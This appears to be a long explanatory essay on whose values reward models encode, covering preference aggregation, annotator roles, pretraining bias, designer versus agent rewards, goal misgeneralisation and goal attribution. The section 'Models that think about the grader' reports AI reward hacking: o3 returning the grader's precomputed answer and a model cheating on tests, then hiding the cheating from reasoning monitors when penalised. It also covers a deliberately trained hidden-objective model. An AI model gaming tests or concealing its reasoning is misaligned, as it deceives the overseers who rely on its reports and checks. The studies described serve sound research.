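If we double U₁ and halve w₁, W stays the same. "Equal weights" therefore has no definite meaning until someone decides how one person's unit of utility compares with another's. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in one another's place, but this requires information beyond their choices. The economist Amartya Sen objected that utilities of this kind represent preferences over gambles and needn't measure how well off anyone is, so their sum needn't measure collective well-being.

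A Bradley–Terry model does not avoid this problem, even though it gives everyone's rewards as numbers that a developer can add. A person's choice probabilities determine only the product of β and the difference between her rewards for the two options. A developer who sets β to 1 for everyone assumes that people who choose equally consistently feel equally strongly. If one annotator's β is really 2, the model doubles her rewards, and they get twice the weight they should in the sum.

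Here are three ways to put the two groups in the 60/40 example on a common scale. All three fit the choices equally well, even if the developer knows who made each choice.

| Assumption | Majority prefers A by | Minority prefers B by | Mean favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups are equally consistent (β = 1) | 2 | 4 | B by 0.4 |
| The minority is four times as consistent (β = 4) | 2 | 1 | A by 0.8 |
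| Everyone's better option is worth 1 and the worse one 0 | 1 | 1 | A by 0.2 |

The first two rows represent different claims about how noisy the groups are. The last row gives everyone the same range, which is equivalent to a majority vote when there are two options. The mean switches from B to A when the minority's β is more than a third higher than the majority's.

Consistency varies between people for reasons largely unrelated to how much they care. Annotators who are tired, hurried or working in a second language will probably make more errors, so their estimated preferences will be weaker and they will have less influence. Someone who always chooses B will appear to have a stronger preference and have more influence. No finite difference in reward fits her choices perfectly, so the size of her estimated preference, and therefore her influence, depends on the penalty the developer puts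 on large rewards.

A patient's choices between gambles can show that full relief from pain is worth three times as much to her as partial relief, but not how the value of her relief compares with that of another patient's. Asking people what they would pay provides a common unit, but it gives more weight to those with more money.

Shirali and colleagues assume that every group makes choices with the same kind and amount of noise, so their average reward already depends on comparing rewards across groups. They treat weighting people equally as the natural default, but say that how to combine rewards is a social and policy question. A policymaker might, for instance, want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

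*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) makes the weights an explicit input. It considers a developer who can ask only a limited number of questions and must decide whom to ask. A person's utility here is a score from 0 to 1 for how accurately the system knows their answers. This puts everyone on the same scale, but only by measuring accuracy instead of how much each person cares about the answers. The paper proves that if the budget is large enough to meet a minimum standard for every group, there are weights for which maximising the weighted sum of utilities meets all those standards. A developer could therefore choose minimum standards instead of weights, but someone would still have to justify those standards.

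## Whose values does a reward model contain?

Even if a developer has decided how much weight to give each person and has recovered the resulting reward function exactly, she can't tell from the function whose values it expresses. The function maps states, actions and outcomes to a number, and it has no variable for the person who holds those values.

Paul and Anna share an office, and each has a reward function that gives 1 when the window is open and 0 when it is shut. Because the two functions give the same output for every input, they are the same function, and no test of the function could show whether it came from Paul or Anna. It could also be the landlord's policy, or a line an engineer typed in for a demonstration. The subscripts in Harsanyi's U₁ and U₂ identify the people but aren't part of the functions. Economists add them because they already know whose utilities they are describing.

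A developer could add the person as an input to the reward function, so that it returns one number for Paul and another for Anna. This amounts to storing a separate reward function for each person. Someone still has to match each function to the right person and tell the system whose function to use when Paul and Anna disagree.

With more data or better assumptions, we could tell whether Maya likes trees or hates traffic, because the two explanations are different reward functions. But whose values a reward function contains depends on how people are connected to it, so we can't settle that in the same way.

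### Four connections to a reward

A person may label the data, write the labelling rules, have interests that the reward serves, or hold the values that the reward expresses. Someone who trains an assistant for their own use may fill all four roles, but in a commercial system the roles are usually split among different people.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers were unusually open about whose preferences they used. About 40 contractors labeled the data, most of them English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the labeling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers supplied the prompts, but the contractors couldn't see what a customer would use an answer for. The system could affect customers, their users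 and other people, whose interests can conflict. For example, a customer may want users to spend as long as possible on its platform when they would rather not. The researchers said they weren't claiming that the contractors, the customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences.

It is harder to say who held the values, because a reward model can contain a value that nobody holds. The researchers told the contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning answers that admit uncertainty. A contractor could follow this rule because it was part of her job, even if she found cautious answers irritating. InstructGPT then hedged too much, sometimes offering several possible answers to a simple question with one fairly clear answer. The researchers considered this a mistake and suspected that their instruction was partly responsible. If they were right, the reward model gave high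 scores to hedging that the researchers didn't want and the contractors may not have cared about.

### Paul's coffee

An observer sees Paul, who is thirsty, fetch himself a coffee. At least three reward functions explain this equally well. They give a reward when

- Paul has coffee,
- whoever is thirsty has coffee, or
- the one who acts has coffee.

A robot with the first would bring coffee to Paul, one with the second would bring it to anyone thirsty, and one with the third would fetch it for itself. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) warn against this last outcome. They write that "we don't want the robot to want coffee!", even though it can learn from people's behaviour in the morning that they want it.

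The observer can't separate the three explanations because the same person, Paul, was thirsty, acted and got the coffee. Two more observations would separate them.

| Situation | Paul has coffee | Whoever is thirsty has coffee | The one who acts has coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul has the last cup and isn't thirsty, but Anna is | He keeps it | He gives it to Anna | He keeps it |
| Paul is thirsty and compares two clips of Anna, who isn't, making a coffee | He prefers the clip in which she gives it to him | He prefers the clip in which she gives it to him | He prefers the clip in which she keeps it |

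The second observation has to involve someone else's action. Watching Paul fetch coffee for years would never separate the first explanation from the third, because he would always be the one acting. Watching Anna fetch her own coffee wouldn't help much either, because it would fit both a shared reward for "the one who acts" having coffee and two separate rewards, one for Paul having coffee and one for Anna having it.

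Suppose both observations favour "Paul has coffee". The robot can infer from this who should get the cup, but not who wants him to have it. Paul may like coffee, or he may dislike it and drink it because his manager insists that he stay alert on the night shift. Anna may also want him to have it, because he is bad-tempered without it. The reward function is the same in each case, and it includes Paul as the person who gets the coffee, not as the person who values it.

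If Paul gives up coffee, a robot that has adopted the goal "Paul has coffee" will keep bringing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose instead to give the robot the fixed objective of optimising reward for the human, and to let it learn what that reward is. In their model, the human and the robot share the same reward function, so nothing in the function itself makes it the human's. The designers make it the human's when they define the problem, by choosing which player is the human and letting only that player know the function at the start. They therefore have to decide in advance whether that player is Paul, Anna or the manager, and they can't settle this by observing Paul's coffee drinking.

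### Values that the labels didn't supply

The four connections leave out pretraining. A reward model usually starts as a language model, so some of its scores may come from the text that the language model was trained on rather than from the labels.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues examined ten reward models that scored well on RewardBench. They had each model score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and these models have between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them. Two of the models came from the same developer, who built one on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the Llama-based one to "freedom".

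Several of the same researchers investigated where this difference comes from (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*). They used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. *Agency* words, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, and *communion* words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. The researchers used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effects were medium-sized. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words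 for the Llama-based models.

The underlying language models already differed in the same way before they were turned into reward models. Llama gave higher probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

In the most informative experiment, the researchers trained reward models from a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, using the same labelled comparisons and settings. With a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through. In runs on another dataset, with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 comparisons largely closed it. In exploratory runs with that much data, a third family of models, Qwen, still differed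 from the other two. A pair of reward models from other researchers showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method deliberately preserves part of the original language model, which may explain the gap.

Since the labels were identical, they can't explain why the two reward models differed. Some of the gap is probably estimation error, because more comparisons reduced it. Some may be ambiguity that no amount of such data would remove. Annotators mostly compare full answers to ordinary requests, so their choices give little evidence about whether "love" should score higher than "freedom" as a one-word answer, and the score depends on how the network generalises. The experiments don't show how large this effect is in longer answers or in chatbots trained on these scores. The controlled runs also used models with only two or three billion parameters.

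The values come from the people who wrote the text only in a loose sense. Millions of people wrote it, for other purposes, and none of them decided that freedom should score higher than love.

### Comparing the scores with people's opinions

Researchers can also ask whose opinions the scores resemble. In the 2025 study of one-token answers, Christian and colleagues also compared the ten reward models with EloEverything, a website where over 12,000 users had made 1.8 million choices between people, things and ideas from Wikipedia. The average Kendall rank correlation between a model and the website was 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means a model and the website ordered about 65% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected by chance. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs.

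Some of the disagreements are disturbing. "Black people" ranked about 203rd of more than 7,000 items on the website but averaged 6,591st across the models. The researchers suggest that identity terms appear unusually often in the harmful answers that annotators reject, so a reward model learns to give the terms themselves low scores. If so, rejecting harmful answers produced a ranking that the annotators may not have intended. A difference from the website's ranking isn't always an error in the model, though, because the website's users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and could ask for more context.

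In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with groups of people. One of her sources was OpinionQA, which contains 493 questions from Pew surveys with answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. She had each model score every answer to a question, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how closely these matched the percentage of each group that chose each answer, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible match) to 1 (a perfect match).

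The closeness of the match depended mainly on the model. On PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the models tended to match the same groups better. In OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings of the groups was 0.67. The models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and did worst for Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal. Telling a model which group to answer for had little effect, and usually made the match slightly worse.

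The measure may account for part of this pattern. If a model gives the possible answers similar scores, the percentages will be fairly even, and they will match a group with divided opinions better than one whose members mostly agree. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may give different results.

Even a perfect match between a model's scores and Southerners' answers wouldn't mean that Southerners had labelled the data, written the rules or benefited from the result. Two groups can also give the same answers for different reasons, and a model's scores would match both.

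### What "values" means

These studies measure different things, from scores for single words to answers in opinion surveys, and call them all values. The wider literature is no more precise. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. Another survey, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), found that papers used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably.

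*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system might follow. Suppose Paul, who has been sleeping badly, asks the robot late one evening to bring him a coffee as fast as possible.

| The robot follows Paul's | What it might do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Grab the nearest coffee, which is Anna's |
| Intentions | Make him a fresh one quickly |
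| Revealed preferences | Bring a second cup an hour later, because he usually fetches one |
| Informed preferences | Bring decaf, if he would choose it once he knew that coffee was keeping him awake |
| Interests | Bring whatever is best for him, even if he would never choose it |
| Values | Leave the last of the coffee for Anna, if he believes that people should take turns |

The first four rows depend on what Paul says, means, does or would choose. His interests are what is good for him, so a reward function could serve them without expressing anything he wants. Gabriel uses "values" to mean beliefs about what is right, held by a person or a society. These beliefs can conflict with what Paul wants for himself.

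*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode any of the six. The learning method gives some indication of which one. Ordinary IRL is designed to recover revealed preferences, while methods that correct for a person's biases come closer to informed ones. But if a robot's reward function assigns a high number to "Paul has decaf", that number doesn't show whether Paul would choose decaf on reflection or a doctor thinks he should have it.

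Gabriel favours a system that follows principles combining several of these, because each has problems on its own. A system can follow instructions too literally, and people can want things that harm themselves or others. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) calls Gabriel's definition of values too vague to put into practice, and proposes to define them as criteria that people use in choosing and that aren't merely instrumental. Researchers could then collect these criteria, for example by asking Paul which one led him to leave the coffee for Anna, but they would still have to decide whom to ask.

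### What a record can settle

A developer might reply that she can keep records of where the values came from, so she doesn't need to find their source by examining the reward model. A good record would list who labelled each comparison, what instructions they had, who wrote those instructions and who settled the difficult cases. It would answer many of the questions about Paul's office window, where knowing that the data came from Paul is enough to attribute the function to him. It would also let outsiders check a company's claim that its system reflects the public's views.

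However, records of labels don't show the influence of the language model a reward model is built on. In the experiment with identical comparisons, the Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models would have had the same record, but they scored agency and communion differently. The developer could add the name of the language model and a list of the text it learned from, but it would still be very difficult to work out which of that text raised the score of "freedom".

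It is harder to tell whose values a reward model contains when no person labels the data. In constitutional AI, designers write a set of principles and a language model judges which answers follow them. Documentation can include the designers' names, but the model's understanding of a word like "harmful" comes from its training text. Ahmed and colleagues describe a broader move from human annotators to synthetic data and language-model judges.

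Even a complete record does not establish what the labels were for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have. For example, most annotators might mark an answer as offensive while the designer disagrees.

- If their job is *extension*, they apply the designer's own judgement to cases that she has no time for, so she can simply overrule them.
- If they provide *evidence*, about what is offensive or about what the community finds offensive, she should take their verdict as a reason to think that she is wrong.
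- If they have *authority*, she has a reason to follow their verdict even if she remains sure that they are mistaken.

The labels could be identical in all three cases, and the instructions may not show which case applies. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne notes that this doesn't specify whether to apply company policy, their own views or the standards of their community. Contractors may have interpreted the instruction differently, and a record of it wouldn't show how each of them did.

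Whether it matters that annotators differ from the public depends on their role. It doesn't matter when their role is extension, and Coyne expects designers to end up with annotators who resemble the designers themselves. OpenAI's hiring fits this role, since it favoured applicants who agreed with its researchers. Evidence about a community's views normally requires a sample that reflects the community, but evidence about harm may require a wide range of people, including small minorities. This is because people outside a group often can't foresee how something will hurt its members.

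Authority is the hardest to establish. Coyne argues nobody acquires it just by being hired to label data. A group of annotators might have some if they were a random or representative sample of the population, like a small legislature, and if the company had agreed to be bound by their decisions. A company that selects annotators for their agreement with its staff and then says the public decided claims an authority its annotators never had. Coyne warns that this can make the company seem less responsible for harm than it is.

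Gabriel argues that more data can't determine whose values a system should learn. To learn values from behaviour, a designer must first decide whose behaviour to include, and whether to leave out people who are plainly cruel or unreasonable. Because people disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks the aim should be to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection.

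Labels provide little evidence that people endorse the rules used to produce them. An annotator may follow a rule she would vote against, and most people affected by the system have never seen the rules. To find out whether they accept the rules, someone would have to show them the rules, explain what the system does as a result, and ask.

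## Do the values in a reward belong to the AI system trained on it?

A language model trained on a reward that favours hedging will probably hedge, but it doesn't follow that the model values hedging or getting the reward. The annotators, the designer and the people the system serves may each hold some of the values in a reward, and the trained system may too.

Satinder Singh and others argued in *On Separating Agent Designer Goals from Agent Goals* (2010) that the common practice of calling the reward function an AI system's goal confuses two roles of a reward. The designer uses the reward to judge how well the agent has done, and the agent's algorithm uses it to choose what to do. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls the first role *preferences* and the second *parameters*. A parameter is a setting of the agent, like the number of moves it looks ahead, and the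 designer can change it without changing what she wants.

### When a different reward serves the designer better

*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) gives the example of a designer who only wants her chess program to win. She might still reward it for taking the opponent's queen, because wins are rare and the program needs more frequent feedback to learn.

In one of Sorg's experiments, the best reward for the agent reverses the designer's preferences. The agent moves around a 6 × 6 grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. It can eat worms on the spot, but it can eat a fish only if it has carried an uneaten worm to the fish's corner. The designer's reward is 1 for each fish and 0.04 for each worm. The agent starts with no knowledge of the grid and learns by trial and error. For a range of time limits, Sorg searched for the agent reward that would earn the designer the most.

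| Steps available | Best reward for the agent |
|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | A little for worms, nothing for fish |
| About 12,000 to 25,000 | A lot for worms, a penalty for fish |
| 26,000 or more | A lot for fish, a penalty for worms |

In the middle row, the agent has time to learn to fish but not enough left to benefit from it. The penalty keeps it eating worms, which earns more of the designer's reward. In the bottom row, the penalty for worms stops the agent from eating its bait. An agent given the designer's own reward, shifted by whichever constant worked best, needed about 40,000 steps before fishing was worthwhile.

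Someone who found the agent from the middle row could read its reward function from its code, without having to infer it. They would still be wrong about the designer if they assumed the function described what she wants.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) report a bigger effect in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. A simulated bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors, and whenever it eats one, a new worm appears elsewhere. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's square, and it plans as if what it currently observes were all there is to know, so it doesn't keep track of where it has already looked. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible.

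| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating worms | 0.009 |
| Moves at random | 6 |
| Rewarded mostly for doing what it hasn't done recently | 75 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 115 |

The reward in the third row gives 0.147 for a worm and up to 0.989 for an action that the bird hasn't recently taken in that place. The designer rewards novelty only because it makes a forgetful bird search systematically.

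The benefit depends on the agent's limits. In another version, the bird could see the worm, and Sorg and colleagues varied how far ahead it could plan. Once it could plan eight moves ahead, as far as it ever needed to, no other reward did better than the designer's own. They expect the same of any agent without limits. Finding a good reward for a limited agent takes computing time that the agent could have spent on planning. But Bratman and colleagues found that in the board game Othello, given the same time per move, agents that spent part of it learning a reward did better than agents that spent all of it planning with the designer's reward.

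A reward can make up for an agent's false beliefs. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* proves that if the designer can set the reward separately for each combination of observation and action, an agent that plans with an arbitrarily bad model of the world can follow the same policies as one that needs no model. A reward chosen this way combines the designer's aims with corrections for the agent's mistakes, and you can't tell from the function alone which part is which.

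*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, applies the same framework to evolution, using evolutionary success as the standard instead of a designer's preferences. An animal may find sweet food rewarding because this helped its ancestors reproduce, without any interest in how many descendants it leaves.

### Who holds the preferences?

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out what someone's preferences must be like for this to hold. The paper calls goals *subjective* if the agent holds the preferences and can compute the reward from what it observes. It calls them *objective* if a designer holds the preferences and sends the agent a reward based on what she observes, which may include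 things the agent can't see.

Their theorem concerns preferences over courses of events and gambles between them. A reward function, together with a discount factor that may vary from one event to another, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms of utility theory. The fifth requires that adding the same event before two courses multiplies the difference in value between them by a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that event. For example, if one course is better than another by 10 and that number is 0.9, it is better by 9 when both come after the event.

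A designer's preferences may not meet these conditions. Suppose she wants as many deliveries as possible while keeping the expected number of accidents below a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such preferences can violate two of the four standard axioms. When they do, no reward of this form represents them fully.

The theorem assumes that whose preferences are at issue has already been settled. When the goals are objective, it establishes whether some reward can express what the designer wants. It doesn't involve the agent's own preferences, if the agent has any, so it provides no evidence about whether an agent trained on that reward will come to want the same thing.

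### What training does with a reward

Many systems learn by *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine its output. In the simplest version, after the agent takes action a in state s, training changes the weights θ to

θ + αG∇log π(a|s),

where G is the return that followed and α sets the size of the step. The term ∇log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely.

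For example, a policy with a single weight θ might press button A with probability σ(θ) and button B otherwise, where σ is the logistic function. If it presses A and gets a return of 1, then with a learning rate of α = 1, the weight rises from 0 to 0.5 and the probability of pressing A rises from 50% to 62%. After enough repetitions, the policy presses A almost every time, and it keeps doing so after training ends and the rewards stop. Training used the return only to multiply the change to the weight, and the policy never received the return as an input and doesn't need to represent it.

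In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that agents trained with reward won't want reward by default. He imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations just before it, such as those for recognising and reaching for rubbish. The robot may later work out what the button does, but training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, not about the button, so it has no obvious motive to seize the button and press it.

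The argument is weaker for agents that calculate with rewards. Sorg's bird compares plans by adding up the rewards it expects from each, and would choose differently as soon as someone changed the reward function, so it is natural to call that function the bird's goal. A language model trained on the scores of a separate reward model contains no such function that anyone could look up.

### Goals that fit the same training

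If an agent does acquire a goal in training, the reward may not determine which one. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with the video game CoinRun. An agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

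The reward for the coin was correct throughout, but in training "get the coin" and "get to the end" led to the same actions and so to the same rewards. An observer inferring a reward from behaviour faces the same ambiguity, and here training resolved it in a way the designers hadn't intended. Mixing in some levels with the coin elsewhere made the failure less common, just as a second environment helps in IRL.

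Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind reported a similar case in 2022. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could do this by following a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, though an agent that wanted reward would have had good reason to stop.

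These were small networks that played simple games and had no information indicating that they were being trained. Language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train and test such models.

### Models that think about the grader

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at a set of research engineering tasks. In one task it was supposed to make a program faster, but it instead wrote code that found and returned the answer the grading program had already computed. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this sort of cheating, it answered no every time.

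Such models sometimes write out a plan to cheat in their reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI describe a model that worked out how to make its code's tests pass without solving the problem, and wrote that it would do so.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether a model can aim at whatever its graders favour. The researchers trained a model on documents describing supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of these quirks. The model also exploited others that it had only read about. A habit built up by past rewards can't explain this, because those behaviours had never been rewarded. The researchers set out to produce such a model,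 so their result shows that one is possible but doesn't show that such models are common.

These findings count more against Turner's prediction than against the account of training he drew it from. His robot had no motive to press the button because its training had never strengthened thoughts about the button. A model that has learned to program by passing tests may have thought about the tests in thousands of successful attempts, and training will have strengthened those thoughts too.

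It is still unclear what o3 was aiming at. It might treat passing the tests as the task itself, pursue a high score for its own sake, or apply tricks that worked in training without any further aim. All three would lead it to cheat on a graded task. Its answers to METR count against the more charitable explanation that it had misunderstood the user. To distinguish between the other three, researchers would have to vary the grading, for example by giving o3 tasks whose tests it knows nobody will run.

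### Preferences measured by questionnaire

Another approach is to ask a model what it prefers and fit a utility function to its answers. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from sums of money to events in world politics, and asked which was preferable. The researchers presented each pair in both orders. They then fitted the normal-distribution model that Fang and colleagues use for annotators, which gives each outcome a mean and a standard deviation.

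More capable models gave more consistent answers. For the largest models, the chance of a *cycle* among three outcomes, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of capable models better than those of weak ones. Linear functions of a model's internal activity could predict the utilities, which suggests that the models represent something like these utilities when they answer.

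Some of the preferences were unwelcome. The researchers used the fitted utilities to estimate how many lives in one country a model would exchange for a life in another, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

That figure depends on an assumption about the shape of the utility function. For each country, the researchers assumed that saving N lives has a utility of

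a log N + b,

and estimated a and b. Suppose that a is 1 for two countries and that their values of b differ by 2.3. Then N has to be ten times larger in one country for the utilities to match, because log 10 is about 2.3. If a were 0.5 instead, the same difference in b would imply a ratio of 100. A modest gap in utility can therefore become a startling exchange rate.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell raise a more basic objection in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They revisited the comparison of lives and found that the result was sensitive to whether the model had to choose. Forced choices can also hide indifference in human annotators, but the problem can be worse with a model, because it may break ties the same way every time. If a model has no preference between two lives but always picks the one in the poorer country when forced to choose, its answers will be perfectly consistent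 and the fit will show a strong preference.

A model also gives nothing up when it answers a questionnaire, and its answers have no effect on the outcomes it ranks. It may rank one outcome above another and still do nothing to bring about the higher-ranked one when it has the chance. The utilities would be better evidence of the model's goals if they also predicted what it does in long tasks where it has to give something up.

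### What would the preference belong to?

If a model's choices pass all these tests, they are consistent, which is a real finding because they could have failed. But a system can rank outcomes consistently without wanting any of them. A spreadsheet that scores every outcome by the number of letters in its description would have complete preferences with no cycles, and nobody would say it wants long descriptions. A language model's rankings might similarly come from how favourably people write about each outcome.

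If there is a preference, it could belong to several things. A model told to play a pirate may consistently choose gold over books, and that preference seems to belong to the pirate, the character the prompt describes. Without such a prompt, most commercial models answer as an assistant whose manner and opinions come from fine-tuning, and a preference could belong to this trained persona. Or it might belong to the network as a whole and influence every character the model plays. These possibilities lead to different predictions about the model's behavior.

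| The preference belongs to | It should disappear when |
|---|---|
| A character that the prompt describes | The prompt describes someone else |
| The trained persona | The model plays another character, or researchers use the version from before fine-tuning |
| The network as a whole | Further training changes the weights |

A single questionnaire, however long, can't distinguish between the rows. Repeating it with different characters and with earlier versions of the model would help. Even then, a preference that appears in every character might only reflect something that nearly all the training text has in common.

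### When is it right to speak of goals?

The spreadsheet and the pirate raise the question of what it takes to have a goal. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for predicting something's behaviour by working out what it ought to do, given what it believes and wants. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from its circuits, but a strong player can often do it by looking for the best move. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, then the system has beliefs and desires, and there is no deeper fact about whether it really has them.

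By Dennett's test, the pirate has goals, because we can predict what he'll say next much better by asking what a pirate would want than by examining the network's weights. The assistant has goals for the same reason. The test is therefore easy to pass, and it allows several holders of goals to share one network. The test helps little with the spreadsheet, except to show that we gain nothing by attributing desires to it when we can just count letters.

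Orseau, McGill and Legg turned that last point into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a system either as a *device*, which is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, or as an *agent*, which is a goal together with a method of pursuing it. An observer assigns a prior probability to each description, watches the system, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is to be an agent.

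For example, a robot on a floor of 100 squares makes 12 moves, all up or to the right, and arrives at a charger. A device that moves at random in four directions would make these moves with probability (1/4)¹². An agent heading for the charger would make them with a probability of roughly (1/2)¹², because at most steps it could choose between two equally short directions. The observer didn't know in advance which of the 100 squares an agent might want to reach, so the agent's probability is divided by 100. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, the odds are 2¹²/100, or about 41 to 1, in favour of an agent.

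Suppose the observer now considers ten simple devices, one of which moves up or right at random. That device also gives the path a probability of (1/2)¹², but it is one of only ten devices, while the agent's goal is one of 100 squares. The odds are now about 10 to 1 in favour of a device. The CoinRun agent is a similar case, because "it wants to reach the end of the level" and "it runs right and jumps over things" predict nearly the same behaviour.

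Dennett holds that ascribing goals to a system is justified by how well it predicts the system's behavior. Orseau and colleagues also require the ascription to do better than the best description of the system as a device without goals, and their answer is a matter of degree. Their test is more precise, but its result depends on which goals and devices the observer considers and how probable she thinks each one is beforehand. A device with a separate instruction for every situation could imitate any agent exactly, and only a prior against long lists of instructions rules it out. That prior is an assumption, like the preference for simplicity that Armstrong and Mindermann considered.

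### Changing the situation, and looking inside

An observer who can intervene depends less on these assumptions. If she moves the charger to the opposite corner and the robot turns round, she can rule out the device that only moves up or right. If she then puts a barrier in the way and the robot finds a route round it, a device would need another instruction to do the same, whereas the agent needs nothing new. Moving the coin in CoinRun and replacing the partner who knew the order of the spheres were both interventions of this kind.

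Researchers can also intervene on a neural network's internal activity. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that learned to steer a mouse to cheese, which in training was always near the top right of the maze. The researchers found eleven channels, parts of one layer of the network, that tracked the cheese's position. They could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity in these channels.

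This is better evidence of a goal than the mouse's route alone, because it identifies something inside the network that represents the target and affects the choice of path. But the network pursued the cheese in some mazes and the top right corner in others, so neither "it wants cheese" nor "it wants the corner" is quite right.

Similar methods exist for language models. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattering the user, and strengthened a trait by adding its direction to that activity. If adding such a direction changed a model's measured preferences but not its knowledge, that would be a reason to attribute those preferences to the persona. In the study by Marks and colleagues, four teams tried to discover the model's hidden aim without knowing how it had been trained. The three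 teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one without that access failed.

A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity, but it is less reliable evidence of the model's aims. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model in training for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Anyone judging its aims by that reasoning would have thought it had improved.

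Researchers can agree about what every channel in a network does and still disagree about whether the network wants anything. Even a thermostat has a part that represents the target temperature, and turning the dial changes what the thermostat does. Whether a network with a movable target has a goal in the sense a person does depends on what else one thinks a goal requires, such as beliefs, plans that adapt over time, or experience.

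### Reward is not a measure of welfare

Even if a system had values of its own, its reward would probably not measure how well its life is going, because very different rewards can produce the same model. Suppose that one developer scores good answers 1 and bad answers 0, while another scores them −9 and −10. Many training methods subtract the average score before they update the weights. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, both developers then use 0.5 and −0.5, and with the same starting point and the same random choices they end up with identical models. It would be odd to conclude that the second model's life had gone worse than the first's.

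When a constant does make a difference, designers choose it for technical reasons. In the experiment with fish and worms, Sorg gave some agents the designer's own reward plus a constant, because the constant affects how a new agent explores. Although neither the worms nor the designer's preferences changed, the best constant made the reward for eating a worm slightly positive in runs of less than about 40,000 steps and slightly negative in longer ones.

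Most language models receive no reward after training, so a measure of welfare based on reward would have no data from the period when people use them. Some philosophers hold that a being's welfare consists in getting what it prefers. On that theory, measured preferences would be more relevant than reward, but only if the system, its persona or one of its characters actually has those preferences.

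## How should an objective be set when the reward stays uncertain?

Even after fitting rewards to everything people have done and said, a designer may have several candidates left. She still has to choose an outer objective, and can either pick one candidate or give the system all of them, with a probability for each.

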